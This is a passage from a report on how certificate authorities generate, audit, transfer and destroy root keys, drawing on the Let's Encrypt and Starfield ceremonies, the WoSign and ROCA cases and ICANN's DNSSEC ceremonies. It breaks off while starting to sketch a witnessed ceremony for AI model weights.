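| Ceremony | 3 September 2025, Utah | 27–28 August 2025, Phoenix, Arizona |
| Auditor, and date of report | BDO, 30 September 2025 | Schellman, 18 September 2025 |
| Root keys covered | 2 | 3 |
| Script | One, with its date | 14 entries, each with a version or date |
| Identifiers for each root | Certificate hash, key identifier | Certificate hash, key identifier, serial number |

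Starfield's main script is version 1.0 of a document for creating root and intermediate certificates. The other entries are procedures for particular jobs, most of them updated in the weeks before the ceremony. The one for signing intermediate certificates dates from June 2024. Two procedures, for generating roots and for backing up to a second HSM, appear twice with the same dates in both management's assertion and Schellman's report. Staff may have run them twice, or someone may have pasted the lines twice.

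The list would help anyone investigating these keys years later. An investigator could ask for the backup procedure of 29 July 2025 by name, and Starfield could not easily deny having had one. With Let's Encrypt, the investigator could ask for a script dated 3 September 2025 but would have less idea of what should be in it.

A title and a date don't establish a document's exact contents. Both auditors gave a hash for every root certificate, but neither gave one for a script. Including the script's hash would have added one line to the report. The CA could then have kept the script confidential, and an investigator who later received a copy could have checked that it was the version the auditor reviewed.

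Schellman marked the cover of its report "Proprietary & Confidential," but GoDaddy posted it on a public website. An unpublished report would give the public no assurance.

### The missing field

Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates at 18:37 UTC on 8 May 2026, as soon as engineers learned of a possible problem, according to Cyber Security News' *Let's Encrypt Halts Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Certificate Incident* (2026). Issuance resumed at roughly 21:00, according to mySites.guru (2026), a company that sells website management tools, so the stoppage lasted a little under two and a half hours.

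The problem was that the cross-certificates from the ceremony lacked the field that limits a certificate to identifying websites, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). Let's Encrypt revoked and reissued all three. It did not have to revoke any website's certificate, because those still followed the rules, but it advised some customers to renew theirs so that browsers could follow the corrected chain. It issued from its older intermediates until the repair was complete. It also postponed a wider move to the new ones planned for 13 May, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident*.

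The problem did not affect the private keys of Root YE and Root YR, so Let's Encrypt could keep them and sign new cross-certificates with the keys of ISRG Root X1 and Root X2, as it had in September.

### Which rule Let's Encrypt broke

mySites.guru blamed a breach of the Baseline Requirements, but this appears to be wrong. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-06-18 Minutes of the Server Certificate Working Group* (2026), the certificates complied with the Requirements and broke the policy of the Common CA Database (CCADB). Root programmes use this shared database to keep track of CAs and their certificates, and it has rules of its own. *Cross-Certified Subordinate CA Extensions*, an unofficial copy of part of the Baseline Requirements, contains the relevant exception. A CA could leave the permitted uses unrestricted when it cross-signed a certificate for itself or an affiliate.

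Let's Encrypt dates the CCADB rule to 15 June 2025. On 30 May, Clements (2025), in *Further Improving the CCADB Policy (FEEDBACK REQUESTED)*, had announced that the revised policy would take effect on 1 July. Whichever date is right, the rule was in effect before Gable posted the plan on 18 July and well before the ceremony.

The rule was also hard to interpret. CCADB defines a cross-certificate as one that comes from a different CA owner. Let's Encrypt owned both the old roots and the new ones, so on a literal reading the rule might not have applied. Let's Encrypt reported a violation anyway.

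The following month, Gable (2026), in *Discussion Period Begins*, proposed a ballot, endorsed by people at Google and Mozilla, to add the requirement to the Baseline Requirements. Other CAs quickly disagreed about what the rule meant. Martijn Katerbarg of Sectigo argued that the rule covered only roots dedicated to a single purpose, and that Gable's wording would stop older general-purpose roots from cross-signing for other uses, such as signing documents. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of the Greek CA HARICA thought the ballot was based on a misunderstanding of the CCADB policy, and suggested a narrower rule for website certificates only. The CA/Browser Forum still lists the ballot as under discussion.

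### How the mistake got through

Nobody who commented on the mailing list or on Let's Encrypt's forum in July 2025 mentioned the missing field. The two commenters who asked about compliance, one about Szőke's field and the other about internal names, both checked the plan against the Baseline Requirements. A reviewer could have checked the cross-certificates against all of those Requirements and found nothing wrong. Gable's post shows that Let's Encrypt knew it had to restrict the intermediates to websites, but Let's Encrypt did not apply the same restriction to the cross-certificates.

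On 21 May 2026, Let's Encrypt announced that it had posted a full incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, under number 2038351. In the notices on its own forum, it did not say whether the fault began in the configuration files, the script or the software. A typing mistake by one person is unlikely, since the same field was missing from all three cross-certificates. A configuration that omitted the field would produce this result, and so would software that left it out. BDO's finding that staff carried out every procedure in the script also suggests that the fault existed before the ceremony began.

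If so, watching more closely would not have helped. The auditor's job was to check that people created and protected two keys as planned, and nothing about the incident suggests they didn't. BDO also reviewed the script against industry practice, and a very thorough reviewer might have noticed the missing field. But BDO's criterion concerns how a CA generates keys, which a cross-certificate's permitted uses don't affect.

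A check of the finished certificates has a better chance of catching such errors. Another CA, IdenTrust, told Mozilla (2020) that it had found the same field missing from two intermediate certificates during a final review, before it put them into production. Let's Encrypt found its mistake eight months after the ceremony, when it was already using the new hierarchy. Anyone who read the faulty certificates during those months could have seen that the field was missing.

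## How far can the witness be relied on?

As far as outsiders know, BDO's report on the Let's Encrypt ceremony is accurate about everything BDO set out to check. But Let's Encrypt chose and paid BDO, and a reader who didn't attend the ceremony in Utah has no other account to compare with the report. The Baseline Requirements allow every CA the same arrangement.

### Who pays the auditor

An accounting firm that annoys a CA can lose the next year's work to a more lenient firm. The main check on this is the root programmes, which don't pay the auditor and can refuse its reports, as Mozilla did in 2016 with Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office.

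That office audited WoSign, a Chinese CA. From 1 January 2016 the Baseline Requirements banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash method. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date, which the CA sets itself. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* argues that WoSign kept issuing such certificates and backdated them. Sixty-two had start dates on 20 December 2015, a Sunday. WoSign's staff normally issued this type by hand on working days, with a visible gap for lunch, but the times on these 62 were spread around the clock. Six also contained timestamps from public logs that were 10 to 28 days later than their start dates. WoSign had also bought another CA, StartCom, without telling Mozilla.

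Mozilla criticized the auditor over other faults. In April 2015 Google asked WoSign to compare its certificates with its own practice statement. Most or all of them turned out to have wrong or missing policy codes, and WoSign had put an advertisement in a field meant for verified information. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, Google thought a competent auditor should have caught many of these problems. In 2016 WoSign published a screenshot that seemed to show a network program from December 2011 on one of its validation servers. The industry's security rules generally give certificate authorities six months to install recommended patches, and Mozilla expected the auditor to have noticed the old program.

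Wilson's *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (2016) listed refusing audits from the auditor's Hong Kong office among Mozilla's planned actions. Gervase Markham, who led the investigation, added in the same thread that the ban was permanent and applied worldwide, but only to that office. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) confirmed the ban on 24 October.

None of these documents claims that Ernst & Young went easy on WoSign because WoSign was paying. They describe an auditor that missed things, and it is hard for an outsider to tell whether that happened because the auditor was lenient, unqualified or overstretched. Mozilla also isn't entirely consistent about what auditors are for. When discussing another of WoSign's faults, it says the CA is responsible for disclosing problems to its auditors, rather than the auditors for discovering them. When WoSign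 did disclose something, the auditors reported it. Their report covers 1,132 SHA-1 certificates that WoSign had allowed to run past the start of 2017.

Witnessing a ceremony is easier than carrying out an annual audit. The annual auditor samples a year's work, while the witness watches one scripted event from start to finish and so has less to miss. But a bad witness is much harder to catch. Investigators caught WoSign, and through it the auditor, largely by studying certificates that anyone could download. A ceremony's backup procedure produces no such public evidence, and an auditor who paid no attention to it would probably never be caught. The Hong Kong ban therefore does more to keep auditors honest in annual audits than in ceremonies.

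A root programme could also choose the auditor itself. Mozilla proposed something close to this as a condition of WoSign's return, requiring an auditor it had agreed to and a code review by a security firm it chose. Wilson's plan was less strict and allowed any licensed auditor except the Hong Kong office, although Markham wanted Mozilla to keep the right to approve the security auditor. Mozilla considered these conditions only for a CA that had deceived it.

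### An auditor who did object

Paid auditors do sometimes write down things that their clients would rather they hadn't. In January 2017 BDO USA gave a qualified opinion, meaning a favourable one with a stated exception, on SSL.com, a CA in Houston. It had examined the two months from 20 September to 20 November 2016, during which SSL.com created keys for one intermediate. The script for that ceremony lacked four things:

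- a complete list of the hardware and activation materials
- the physical security requirements for the room
- procedures for storing the hardware and activation materials securely afterwards
- any indication that an independent person had witnessed the ceremony or that someone had filmed it

BDO concluded that SSL.com had not met WebTrust's criterion 4.1, which BDO later applied to Let's Encrypt. SSL.com's management listed the same gaps in its own assertion.

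These gaps matter a lot for custody. An investigator needs a complete list of devices and cards to tell whether she has found everything that could hold or unlock the key, and a storage procedure to know where it should all be. BDO also doesn't say whether anyone witnessed or filmed the ceremony, only that the script gave no indication of it.

The auditor found another problem in the same two months. SSL.com had used one of its root keys on a networked system to sign a subordinate's key remotely, although the criteria require root systems to stay offline.

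SSL.com was applying to join Mozilla's root store at the time. In *Add root certificate(s)*, its chief executive, Leo Grove (posting as "leo"), had asked Mozilla to accept four roots. SSL.com later replaced one of them, the root that the auditor had found in use on a network, with a new version. The auditor's finding may explain the change, but SSL.com gave no reason on Mozilla's bug tracker.

Wu (2017) opened the public discussion with *SSL.com root inclusion request*, which linked only to newer audit reports. After a month without a reply, Mozilla had to ask for reviewers. Andrew Whalley then went through SSL.com's practice statement in detail, but nobody in the thread mentioned the defective script. Mozilla approved all four roots, which Firefox has trusted since version 58.

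BDO USA reported an exception against a paying client, SSL.com, at an awkward moment, and SSL.com still kept it as auditor for the following period, up to June 2017. This is decent evidence against the idea that auditors sign whatever they are given. It would be stronger if the exception had had consequences for SSL.com, since an auditor risks less by reporting faults that nobody acts on.

BDO found the fault during a periodic audit, and it concerned an intermediate. A better test would be an auditor who witnessed a root ceremony and then refused to give a clean opinion, but such cases may never become public. A CA that gets a bad witness report on a new root can destroy the key, fix the script and hold another ceremony the next month, without publishing the report. The published reports are therefore a selected group, and the fact that nearly all of them are clean would be weak evidence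 of how strict the auditors are.

### Inside the device

Even an honest, alert and well-trained auditor can't see how the HSM generates the private key. She sees people enter the room, commands on a screen, and the public key that the HSM returns.

In 2017 a group led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that a software library in chips made by Infineon, a German manufacturer, produced weak RSA keys. The flaw is known as ROCA, for "return of Coppersmith's attack". Some of the affected products had Common Criteria certificates at level 5, one level above the minimum that the Baseline Requirements accept for a CA's own device. The chips went mainly into smart cards, laptops and identity cards, including roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and not into the larger HSMs that CAs generally use. But an auditor at a ceremony relies on the same assurance that these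 products had, which is that a laboratory tested and certified the device.

An RSA modulus $n$ is the product of two secret primes, $p$ and $q$. To find primes faster, Infineon's library looked only at numbers of the form

$$p = kM + (65537^a \bmod M)$$

where $M$ is the product of the first few dozen primes, and $k$ and $a$ are random. Numbers of this form are never divisible by a small prime, which saves time. But there are far fewer of them than there are primes of the same size, and an attacker who knows the form can search for $p$ far more efficiently. For a 2,048-bit key, the researchers estimated that the work would take a single processor core less than 100 years. Someone who rents 3,000 cores could therefore finish in about twelve days. The published attack was not practical against 4,096-bit keys, the size of ISRG Root X1.

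The group found the pattern by generating large numbers of keys on the cards and studying them, without seeing Infineon's code. The resulting test needs only the public key. Because 11 divides $M$, the prime $p$ leaves the same remainder as $65537^a$ when divided by 11. That remainder is always 1 or 10, because 65537 leaves 10 and the powers of 10 leave only 1 or 10. The same goes for $q$, so $n = pq$ must also leave 1 or 10. A sound modulus leaves each remainder from 1 to 10 about equally often, so it would fit this pattern one time in five. When divided by 37, a weak modulus always leaves 1, 10 or 26, which a sound one does one time in twelve. A sound key therefore fits both patterns one time in 60, and checking more small primes makes a false alarm extremely unlikely.

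CAs now have to run such tests on the keys that websites send them. Chris K (2022), of SSL.com, circulated a draft ballot to clarify CAs' duties over weak keys. It included guidance on a flaw in Debian, a version of Linux, and pointed to checking tools that two other CAs, Sectigo and HARICA, maintain. Between 2006 and 2008, the flaw left computers choosing from only about 32,768 keys of each type and size. Since November 2024, the Baseline Requirements have required CAs to reject website keys with the Debian flaw, the ROCA flaw, or two primes that are too close together.

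A CA doesn't have to run these tests on its own new keys, but it easily could. Checking a root's public key for ROCA takes less than a second, and the script could include a step where the auditor does this on her own laptop before anyone signs a certificate. Since root certificates are public, outsiders can repeat the test at any time. An auditor can also compare the HSM's model and firmware version with those on the device's own certificate, and ask to see the setting that stops the key from leaving the device unencrypted.

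But all these tests look for known mistakes. If a manufacturer had built an HSM to compute each key from the device's serial number and a secret kept at the factory, the keys could look random to everyone else, yet the manufacturer could rebuild any of them without touching the device. The ceremony would run as planned, and the auditor would truthfully report that staff had followed every step.

### Outsiders in the room

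ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain name system, runs a more open kind of ceremony. The system translates names such as example.org into network addresses. At its top is the root zone, a list of who runs .com, .org and every other ending. A chain of signatures protects the system, and ICANN holds the key at the start of that chain. Four times a year, it uses this key to sign the shorter-lived keys for day-to-day signing by Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Software that checks the signatures starts from the public half of ICANN's key, much as a browser starts from its list of roots. But there is only one such key, so a user who distrusts ICANN can't switch to a competitor.

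ICANN's *System and Organization Controls Report* describes how the ceremonies worked in the year to November 2023. They alternated between two sites. ICANN filmed them and published the scripts and other records. Any operation on the key in an HSM required at least three of seven smart cards. Each site had seven "crypto officers", one for each card, who came from the wider internet community and had no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign. Another seven people each kept a share of the key that protects the backups, for use after a disaster. When ICANN began the ceremonies in 2010, it required five shares for such a recovery.

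| | Minimum for a CA's root ceremony | ICANN |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to use the key | More than one | Three of seven card holders, with ICANN's staff |
| Outsiders watching | An auditor, in person or on video | Auditor, external witnesses, crypto officers |
| Script | Can stay private | Public |
| Video | Optional if an auditor attends, can stay private | Public |
| Hardware | FIPS 140 level 3, or Common Criteria level 4 | FIPS 140-2 level 4 |

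The ceremony computer had no hard drive and no battery, so it could not keep anything once it was unplugged. It started from a disc whose contents ICANN published, so anyone could hash the published copy and compare the result with the hash from the ceremony.

The crypto officers differ from an auditor because the ceremony can't go ahead without three of them. ICANN thus needs the cooperation of people who don't work for it and who can walk out if they dislike what they see. But the cards stay at ICANN's sites, in safes and tamper-evident bags, so the officers' power depends partly on those safes and on somebody noticing a torn bag. The officers also can't do much on their own, since ICANN's staff lead the ceremony and control access to the equipment.

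ICANN classes the auditor and the external witnesses as "not trusted", which means only that they have no access that could affect the key. This is a good position for a witness, because they can't be a suspect if the key leaks.

ICANN also hires an auditor to examine its controls over a whole year. The resulting SOC 3 report, a type of accountant's report meant for general publication, contains a clean opinion in the same words that BDO used for Let's Encrypt. The auditor did not examine the data-centre companies that host the two sites and manage their outer layers of physical security. It signed the report in July 2024, more than seven months after the period ended. ICANN has evidently decided that observers at the ceremonies don't replace this kind of work. A visitor to four ceremonies a year can't test the alarms or go through the access records.

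As of early October 2026, ICANN was due to replace the key on 11 October. It had generated the new key in April 2024 and published it alongside the old one from January 2025, to give software around the world time to start accepting it. ICANN delayed the only previous change from October 2017 to October 2018 because too many networks seemed unprepared. The long wait between creating the new key and using it also gives anyone who doubts the key plenty of time to examine the records of its creation before depending on it. A CA's customers could do the same if CAs published their scripts and recordings.

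Openness helps most with the problem of who pays the auditor, because the outsiders don't depend on ICANN for audit fees and anyone can check the auditor's account against the video. It doesn't protect against a flawed HSM, though the public record may later show which device made the key. Publication also doesn't ensure careful review. For example, the public comments on Let's Encrypt's plan missed the faulty cross-certificates. ICANN's ceremonies, however, require at least three outsiders to attend and take part.

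### What a camera can replace

Filming the ceremony instead of inviting the auditor has drawbacks, but a good recording shows who was present, the order of the steps and what appeared on the screen. The auditor can replay the backup step as often as needed. A different auditor can review the recording ten years later, for example if the first has lost its standing or researchers have found a fault in that model of HSM. If the auditor attended in person and has since retired, the only record left may be a signed three-page report.

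An auditor in the room can do things that a viewer can't. She can pick up the HSM and read its serial number, look at a bag's seal from both sides, and ask why there is a second laptop on the shelf. She can stop the ceremony if the answer is unsatisfactory. She can also make the ceremony somewhat less predictable, for instance by choosing which of two sealed HSMs the staff will use. That makes it riskier for an insider to tamper with one in advance.

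Filming and attendance cost little compared with running a CA, and Let's Encrypt already does both. But its recording is private, so outsiders can't use it to check BDO. A CA that doesn't want to show the inside of its secure room could still have the auditor print a hash of the recording in the witness report, which would expose any later edits. The hash wouldn't reveal whether someone had staged the ceremony or moved the key off camera.

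## What shows who holds the key after the ceremony?

BDO's witness report on Root YR covers a single day, 3 September 2025. If Chrome adds the root to its store, it could trust the key until September 2040 under the 15-year limit. A copy made at any time before then would be as useful to a thief as one made at the ceremony. During those years, outsiders depend mostly on annual audits, along with some rules for when a key is transferred or reaches the end of its life.

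### Audits without gaps

Mozilla's root store policy requires a full audit at least once a year, from the day a CA generates a key until Mozilla stops trusting that key. Each audit period must start where the last one ended. Google has nearly the same rule for Chrome, where audits must continue until the CA destroys the key or Chrome removes the root. If one month is missing from fourteen years of good audits, the CA can't show, even with a later audit, that nobody copied the key in that month.

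The first annual report to mention a new root may appear long after the ceremony. In *MRSP 3.1* (2026), Ben Wilson of Mozilla's root programme explained that "continuous" refers to the periods under audit, not the dates of the reports. If a CA creates a root inside an environment that auditors already examine, and its controls don't materially change, the root can wait for the next regular audit. A CA has three months after the end of a period to publish its report, so a root created on the first day of an audit year might not appear in one for 15 months. Until then, the witness report is the only auditor's document about that key. Google requires applicants to put a public link to the witness report in the CCADB database, which the Baseline Requirements don't.

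### Keys that nobody uses yet

CAs sometimes generate keys years before they need them. Mozilla calls these "parked keys" until they belong to a certificate. Parked keys are hard for outsiders to check on because they have signed nothing that anyone could find. The CA could also lose track of a parked key more easily than a key it uses every month.

According to Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*, auditors must list parked keys in an annual report for audit periods beginning after 15 March 2025, identifying each key by the SHA-256 hash of its public key. When the CA later puts the key into a certificate, anyone can look for its hash in the older reports. A match shows that the key existed when the first of those reports came out and that an auditor has included it each year since. This stops a CA from presenting a key of unknown origin as one of its well-guarded old keys.

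BDO USA wrote such a report for VikingCloud, a security company that also ran a CA. The report covers 15 keys, all created on 16 August 2023, and lists only each key's date, type, size and hash. For the year to August 2025, BDO reviewed the keys' logs, tested the same kinds of controls as at Let's Encrypt's ceremony, and gave a clean opinion. The report names Chicago and Dallas as the places where VikingCloud kept the equipment, but does not give the number of devices or backups.

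If a CA generates a root key but doesn't create the root certificate the same day, Google also requires an auditor to confirm in writing that the CA protected the key in between.

### Starfield's roots in the next audit

Starfield created three roots in Phoenix in August 2025, so its audit for that calendar year should have covered them. Schellman, which had witnessed the ceremony, signed the annual report almost six months later, on 24 February 2026. GoDaddy's *WebTrust for Certification Authorities Report* lists eleven roots, including two of the August roots, GoDaddy TLS Root CA – R1 and Starfield TLS Root CA – R1. Their hashes match those in the witness report.

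The third, GoDaddy Verified Mark Root CA – VMCR1, is missing. It is for certificates used to verify a company's logo so that mail programs can display it beside the company's messages. WebTrust has a separate audit for CAs that issue these certificates, which KPMG used for another CA in its *Independent Assurance Report* (2025), so VMCR1 may have been audited separately. But someone who wants to follow all three keys from the ceremony has to know that a second report might exist and look for it.

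The annual report also lists three intermediates under each of the two new website roots, with their hashes, which the witness report left out.

The annual report is much less specific about custody. Starfield's management claims that it had effective controls to protect its keys "throughout their lifecycles", and Schellman agrees. Neither says how many copies of the new keys existed on 31 December, or whether the same number had left the ceremony. Schellman also describes eight problems from the year, such as late updates to revocation lists and an email address that rejected attachments. All eight were already on Mozilla's public bug tracker, and none concerned who could use a root key.

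Schellman did find one record-keeping mismatch. Starfield's practice statement named some CAs whose certificates were missing from its public repository. Starfield added the certificates in August 2025, and management said the CAs were restricted and had never issued anything. The omission seems harmless, but an auditor would notice a missing backup device in the same way, by comparing two lists that ought to agree.

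### Controls that nobody exercised

An auditor can test a control only if someone uses it. Entrust, a Canadian CA, runs roots for private purposes such as identifying an organisation's own devices. Deloitte audited these roots for the period from March to mid-September 2025, when Entrust generated and migrated no CA keys. According to Entrust's *Independent Assurance Report*, Deloitte therefore noted that the effectiveness of controls over key generation and migration "could not be evaluated". It still gave a clean opinion on management's statement, which listed both among the controls Entrust maintained.

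Deloitte explains the opinion's limits a page earlier, so the opinion isn't wrong. But a reader who saw only the opinion, or only the WebTrust seal on a website, would think the auditor had checked more than she had. Many controls over root keys are rarely used, so an auditor may have no chance to test them. A CA may go ten years without restoring a key from backup, then do it in a hurry after a fire, when it is most likely to make a mistake without an auditor there to see it.

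A series of clean annual reports is therefore good evidence that a CA has people, records and locked rooms, but weaker evidence about the rare occasions when a key moves. Mozilla similarly complains in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) that the reports in general give only limited visibility into the controls and tests behind their conclusions.

Its remedy is a Detailed Controls Report, which must describe the CA's systems and controls, how the auditor tested each control, the results, and anything left out of the testing. Mozilla requires one for audit years that begin on or after 1 July 2027. A CA that works in calendar years, as Starfield does, would first need one for 2028. The reports can stay confidential, so ordinary users will have to rely on Mozilla to read them. A CA must give Mozilla its latest report within 30 days of a request and may black out only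 narrow, clearly marked parts. Aaron Gable of ISRG worried in Wilson's thread that the reports could make audits substantially more expensive, though he thought the industry would benefit from the detail.

### Google buys two roots

Root keys also change owners. On 11 August 2016, Google took over two roots, R2 and R4, from GlobalSign, another CA. Browsers already trusted both, so Google could have certificates that worked everywhere without waiting years for a new root to spread. The public learned of the transfer about five months later, when Google (2017) announced that it now operated its own roots. Mozilla had known well before then. Its rules at the time required a CA to tell Mozilla about such a sale, but not the public.

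Peter Bowen (2017), in *Google Trust Services roots*, questioned on Mozilla's mailing list whether the handover had met the rules on audits and disclosure. Neither company's audit explicitly covered the two roots for the 50 days from the transfer to the end of Google's audit year on 30 September 2016. The practice statement Google had in force at the time didn't mention them either.

Google answered that it and its auditors had reviewed its policies and procedures before the transfer. It also had an opinion letter from the auditors, which it believed supported the claim that those policies covered the keys. Mozilla's reviewer later accepted this, reasoning that Google had valid audits of its other systems, so the case resembled a CA adding a new root. He also gave the counter-argument that Google had never run a publicly trusted root before and should have had a fresh audit like any newcomer.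 That argument seems stronger to me than it did to Mozilla, but only on the question of custody.

 An audit of Google's other systems says little about keys that had just arrived from another company.

Google's purchase of the R2 root key also left GlobalSign able to issue certificates that browsers traced back to it. Gervase Markham, posting as gerv, noted in *GlobalSign* that GlobalSign still controlled an intermediate under that root, which it was using to move its customers elsewhere. An auditor who confirms that a root key has arrived safely therefore hasn't established who can issue certificates under it.

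Mozilla took no action against Google, as Packt reported, and moved its rules on transfers into its main policy.

### How a handover works now

Under the current version of those rules, a CA that sells a root and moves the hardware has to go through these steps:

1. It tells Mozilla and writes a transfer plan, which auditors review.
2. It stops issuing certificates at the old site.
3. Auditors check that the root is ready to move and that the key material is secure.
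4. The two companies exchange the HSM, or an encrypted copy of the key, together with whatever people need to unlock it. Auditors watch and a camera records.
5. Auditors confirm at the new site that the key arrived and stayed secret on the way.

Requiring both an auditor and a camera is stricter than the Baseline Requirements' rule for creating a root. The seller remains responsible for the key until Mozilla has an auditor's confirmation of the transfer.

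None of the steps expressly requires the seller to destroy its remaining copies. If the companies transfer the key as an encrypted copy, it also stays on the seller's original HSM and backups until someone erases it. A careful auditor would ask about this at the third step, and WebTrust has criteria for leftover copies. But a company that sells its whole CA business may have no reason to pay for another CA audit, and the buyer's auditor examines the buyer rather than the seller.

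On 31 October 2025, VikingCloud agreed to sell its CA business to SSL.com, whose ceremony script BDO had faulted in 2017. The root keys and certificates were to move by 31 March 2026. BDO USA's report on the 15 keys mentions the sale, but the period it examined ended on 31 August 2025. Other reports would need to cover the time from then until the move was complete, which could be up to seven months. SSL.com's auditor could list the same published hashes for any keys that arrived, to show that they are the same keys, but the hashes can't show that VikingCloud kept no copies.

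Mozilla has since tightened its policy on sales. In another thread of the same series, Wilson proposed that the rules cover any transfer of custody of a trusted key, not just the sale of a company. If a deal creates new or greater risk, a public discussion must follow. Selling a CA as a going concern, with the same people and systems, doesn't in itself count as riskier. The final policy includes these rules, which took effect on 1 July 2026.

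WebTrust's criteria also apply when a CA moves a key without selling it, a case the Baseline Requirements don't address. The transportation criterion covers carrying a device from one site to another. Trusted staff have to pack the device and its activation materials under multi-person control, in tamper-evident packaging, and send them so that nobody can use the key en route. The migration criterion covers moving a key from one HSM to another, for example because the old model is going out of support. The CA has to do this in a secure room under multi-person control, and log it.

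### Destroying every copy

WebTrust's criterion on destruction requires a CA to destroy copies of a key that no longer serve a business purpose, and to destroy all remaining copies at the end of the key's life. An auditor can watch staff erase an HSM or shred a smart card, but she needs a count of the copies that starts at the ceremony to know whether staff have brought them all.

Suppose a root key left its ceremony in a main HSM and one backup. The CA later made two more backups for a second site, bringing the total to four. It then migrated the key to a new HSM and erased the old one, so the total rose to five and returned to four. When the key is destroyed, the auditor should expect four devices and ask questions if she sees three. But if somebody made a fifth copy in year six and left it out of the log, she would still see the four devices she expected and issue a clean report.

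CAs had to destroy keys at short notice in 2020. Browsers can use a system called OCSP to check with a CA whether it has revoked a certificate, and the CA signs the answer. A CA may let another key sign these answers by giving it a certificate marked for that purpose. In July 2020 Ryan Sleevi, who worked on certificates at Google, pointed out on Mozilla's mailing list that many CAs had put this mark on ordinary intermediates, which allowed them to sign answers on behalf of the root above them.

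This was dangerous because a root may have many intermediates, some of them run by other companies. Anyone holding the key of a wrongly marked intermediate could declare that a revoked sibling was still valid. They could do the same for their own intermediate, so revoking it wasn't a reliable fix. Issuing a new, unmarked certificate for the same key didn't help either, because the old certificate still existed and matched the key. The dependable solution was to make sure nobody had the key.

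Sleevi therefore wanted CAs not only to revoke but also to destroy the keys, with an auditor witnessing the destruction. Several CAs did this and reported it on Mozilla's bug tracker. An auditor's account was about the best evidence anyone could have offered, but it could cover only the copies the CA had listed. A CA doesn't need a witness when it creates a key for its own intermediate, so there may have been no outsider who knew how many copies of these keys existed originally.

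Mozilla's current policy addresses part of this by requiring the unbroken audits for intermediates as well as roots, from creation onwards. Google may also order a special audit when a CA destroys a private key. Both measures make the count more believable, but they do not help confirm the number it starts from.

### Catching a stolen key in use

If a thief does get a copy of the key and uses it, the public logs of the Certificate Transparency system may reveal the misuse. Before issuing a certificate, a CA sends a near-final version to a log, a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry. The CA puts timestamps from several logs into the certificate, and Chrome rejects a certificate that doesn't have enough of them.

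Since 15 June 2026 Google has also required CAs to log every website certificate before issuing it. A thief won't obey that rule, but Chrome will reject his certificate unless it has the logs' timestamps, and obtaining them makes the certificate public.

The CA is in the best position to notice a certificate it didn't issue, because it can compare the logs with its own records and investigate anything it doesn't recognise. This works especially well for a root key, which signs very little. Let's Encrypt planned eleven certificates for its whole 2025 ceremony, so an unfamiliar intermediate directly under Root YR would stand out at once to anyone looking.

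A thief can avoid detection in several ways. He can attack the many mail servers, apps and command-line tools that check a certificate's signatures but not its timestamps. Logs have traditionally had up to 24 hours to publish an entry, which gives him enough time to read somebody's email. And if neither the owner of the impersonated site nor the CA watches the logs, the entry may go unnoticed.

The logs also record only certificates. A root key can sign revocation lists and OCSP responses too, which never go into a log, so the sort of abuse Sleevi described would have left no trace there. Even a suspicious entry shows only that someone used the key. A thief with a copy, an employee with a card and a hacker inside the CA's network would all produce the same signature.

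The logs also cannot reveal a thief who has not yet used a copied root key, such as a spy agency saving it for one important target in ten years' time. A clean log is therefore good evidence that nobody has used a copy widely against Chrome's users, but very little evidence that no copy exists.

### Limits on the age of a key

Root programmes limit how long a thief can wait to use a copied key by trusting each root for only a set time. Google's *Chrome Browser Update*, a set of slides for the CA/Browser Forum, gives mishandled keys as one reason for a limit, since the chance of mishandling grows with a CA's age. Google first proposed seven years. *Moving Forward, Together* explains that Google settled on 15 after hearing from CAs and studying how widely devices accepted different roots. CAs in Chrome's store had reported using their roots for 15.05 years on average, so the final limit requires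 little change from a typical CA.

A rough calculation shows what the longer limit costs. Suppose that the chance of somebody secretly copying a root key is $p$ in each year, independent of the other years. The chance that at least one copy is loose after $n$ years is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is half a per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration, this comes to about 3.4 per cent after seven years and 7.2 per cent after 15. A longer limit also gives someone who steals the key early more time to use the copy. But a shorter limit means more ceremonies and more handovers from old roots to new ones, and the faulty cross-certificates of 2025 came from such a handover.

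Mozilla also stops trusting a root for websites after 15 years and for email after 18. It counts from the date the key was generated, which it takes from the auditor's witness report, so the report determines when trust in the key ends as well as giving evidence of how the key was generated. If a CA can't produce a report for a root created before July 2012, Mozilla uses the start date in the certificate, which the CA chose itself.

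Both programmes also refuse new roots whose keys are more than five years old at the time of application. Mozilla introduced this rule on 1 July 2026, partly to avoid relying on keys that had gone unused for years. Whoever owns the keys that VikingCloud generated in August 2023 therefore has until August 2028 to propose a root that uses one.

Browsers stop trusting a root key when it reaches their age limit, but the key still exists unless the CA has destroyed every copy. Devices that no longer receive updates may go on accepting the old root for as long as they work. Once Mozilla and Google have removed the root, they no longer require the CA to have it audited, so the CA can keep the key in a cupboard without breaking either programme's audit rules.

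## What would a witnessed ceremony for model weights have to do?

Let's Encrypt generated the Root YR key inside one device, with BDO's staff in the room. A large model's weights change throughout months of training on thousands of chips, and staff save and copy them many times along the way, so there is no single moment of creation for an auditor to witness.

Nobody seems to have published a plan for a witnessed ceremony for model weights, so the one below was put together for this report, mostly from parts that already exist or that people have proposed for other purposes. It has to deal with four differences between weights and a root key.

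| | Root key | Weights | What the ceremony needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | In one device, at one moment | On many machines over months, with changes afterwards | A named checkpoint and a time |
| Copies at the start | None | Checkpoints and backups | An inventory, and deletion in front of the witness |
| Use | Inside the HSM | In the memory of many chips | Encryption, with a key that only approved machines receive |
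| Altered copies | Useless | Still work | A hash of the exact file, and a record of later versions |

### Two terabytes against 512 bytes

Weights are also much bigger, which mostly helps the developer. The modulus of ISRG Root X1 takes up 512 bytes. Mistral, a French developer, puts its Mistral Large 4 at 1.05 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes each, they fill 2.1 terabytes, about four billion times as much. Sending them over a connection of $r$ bits per second takes

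$$t = \frac{8 \times 2.1 \times 10^{12}}{r}$$

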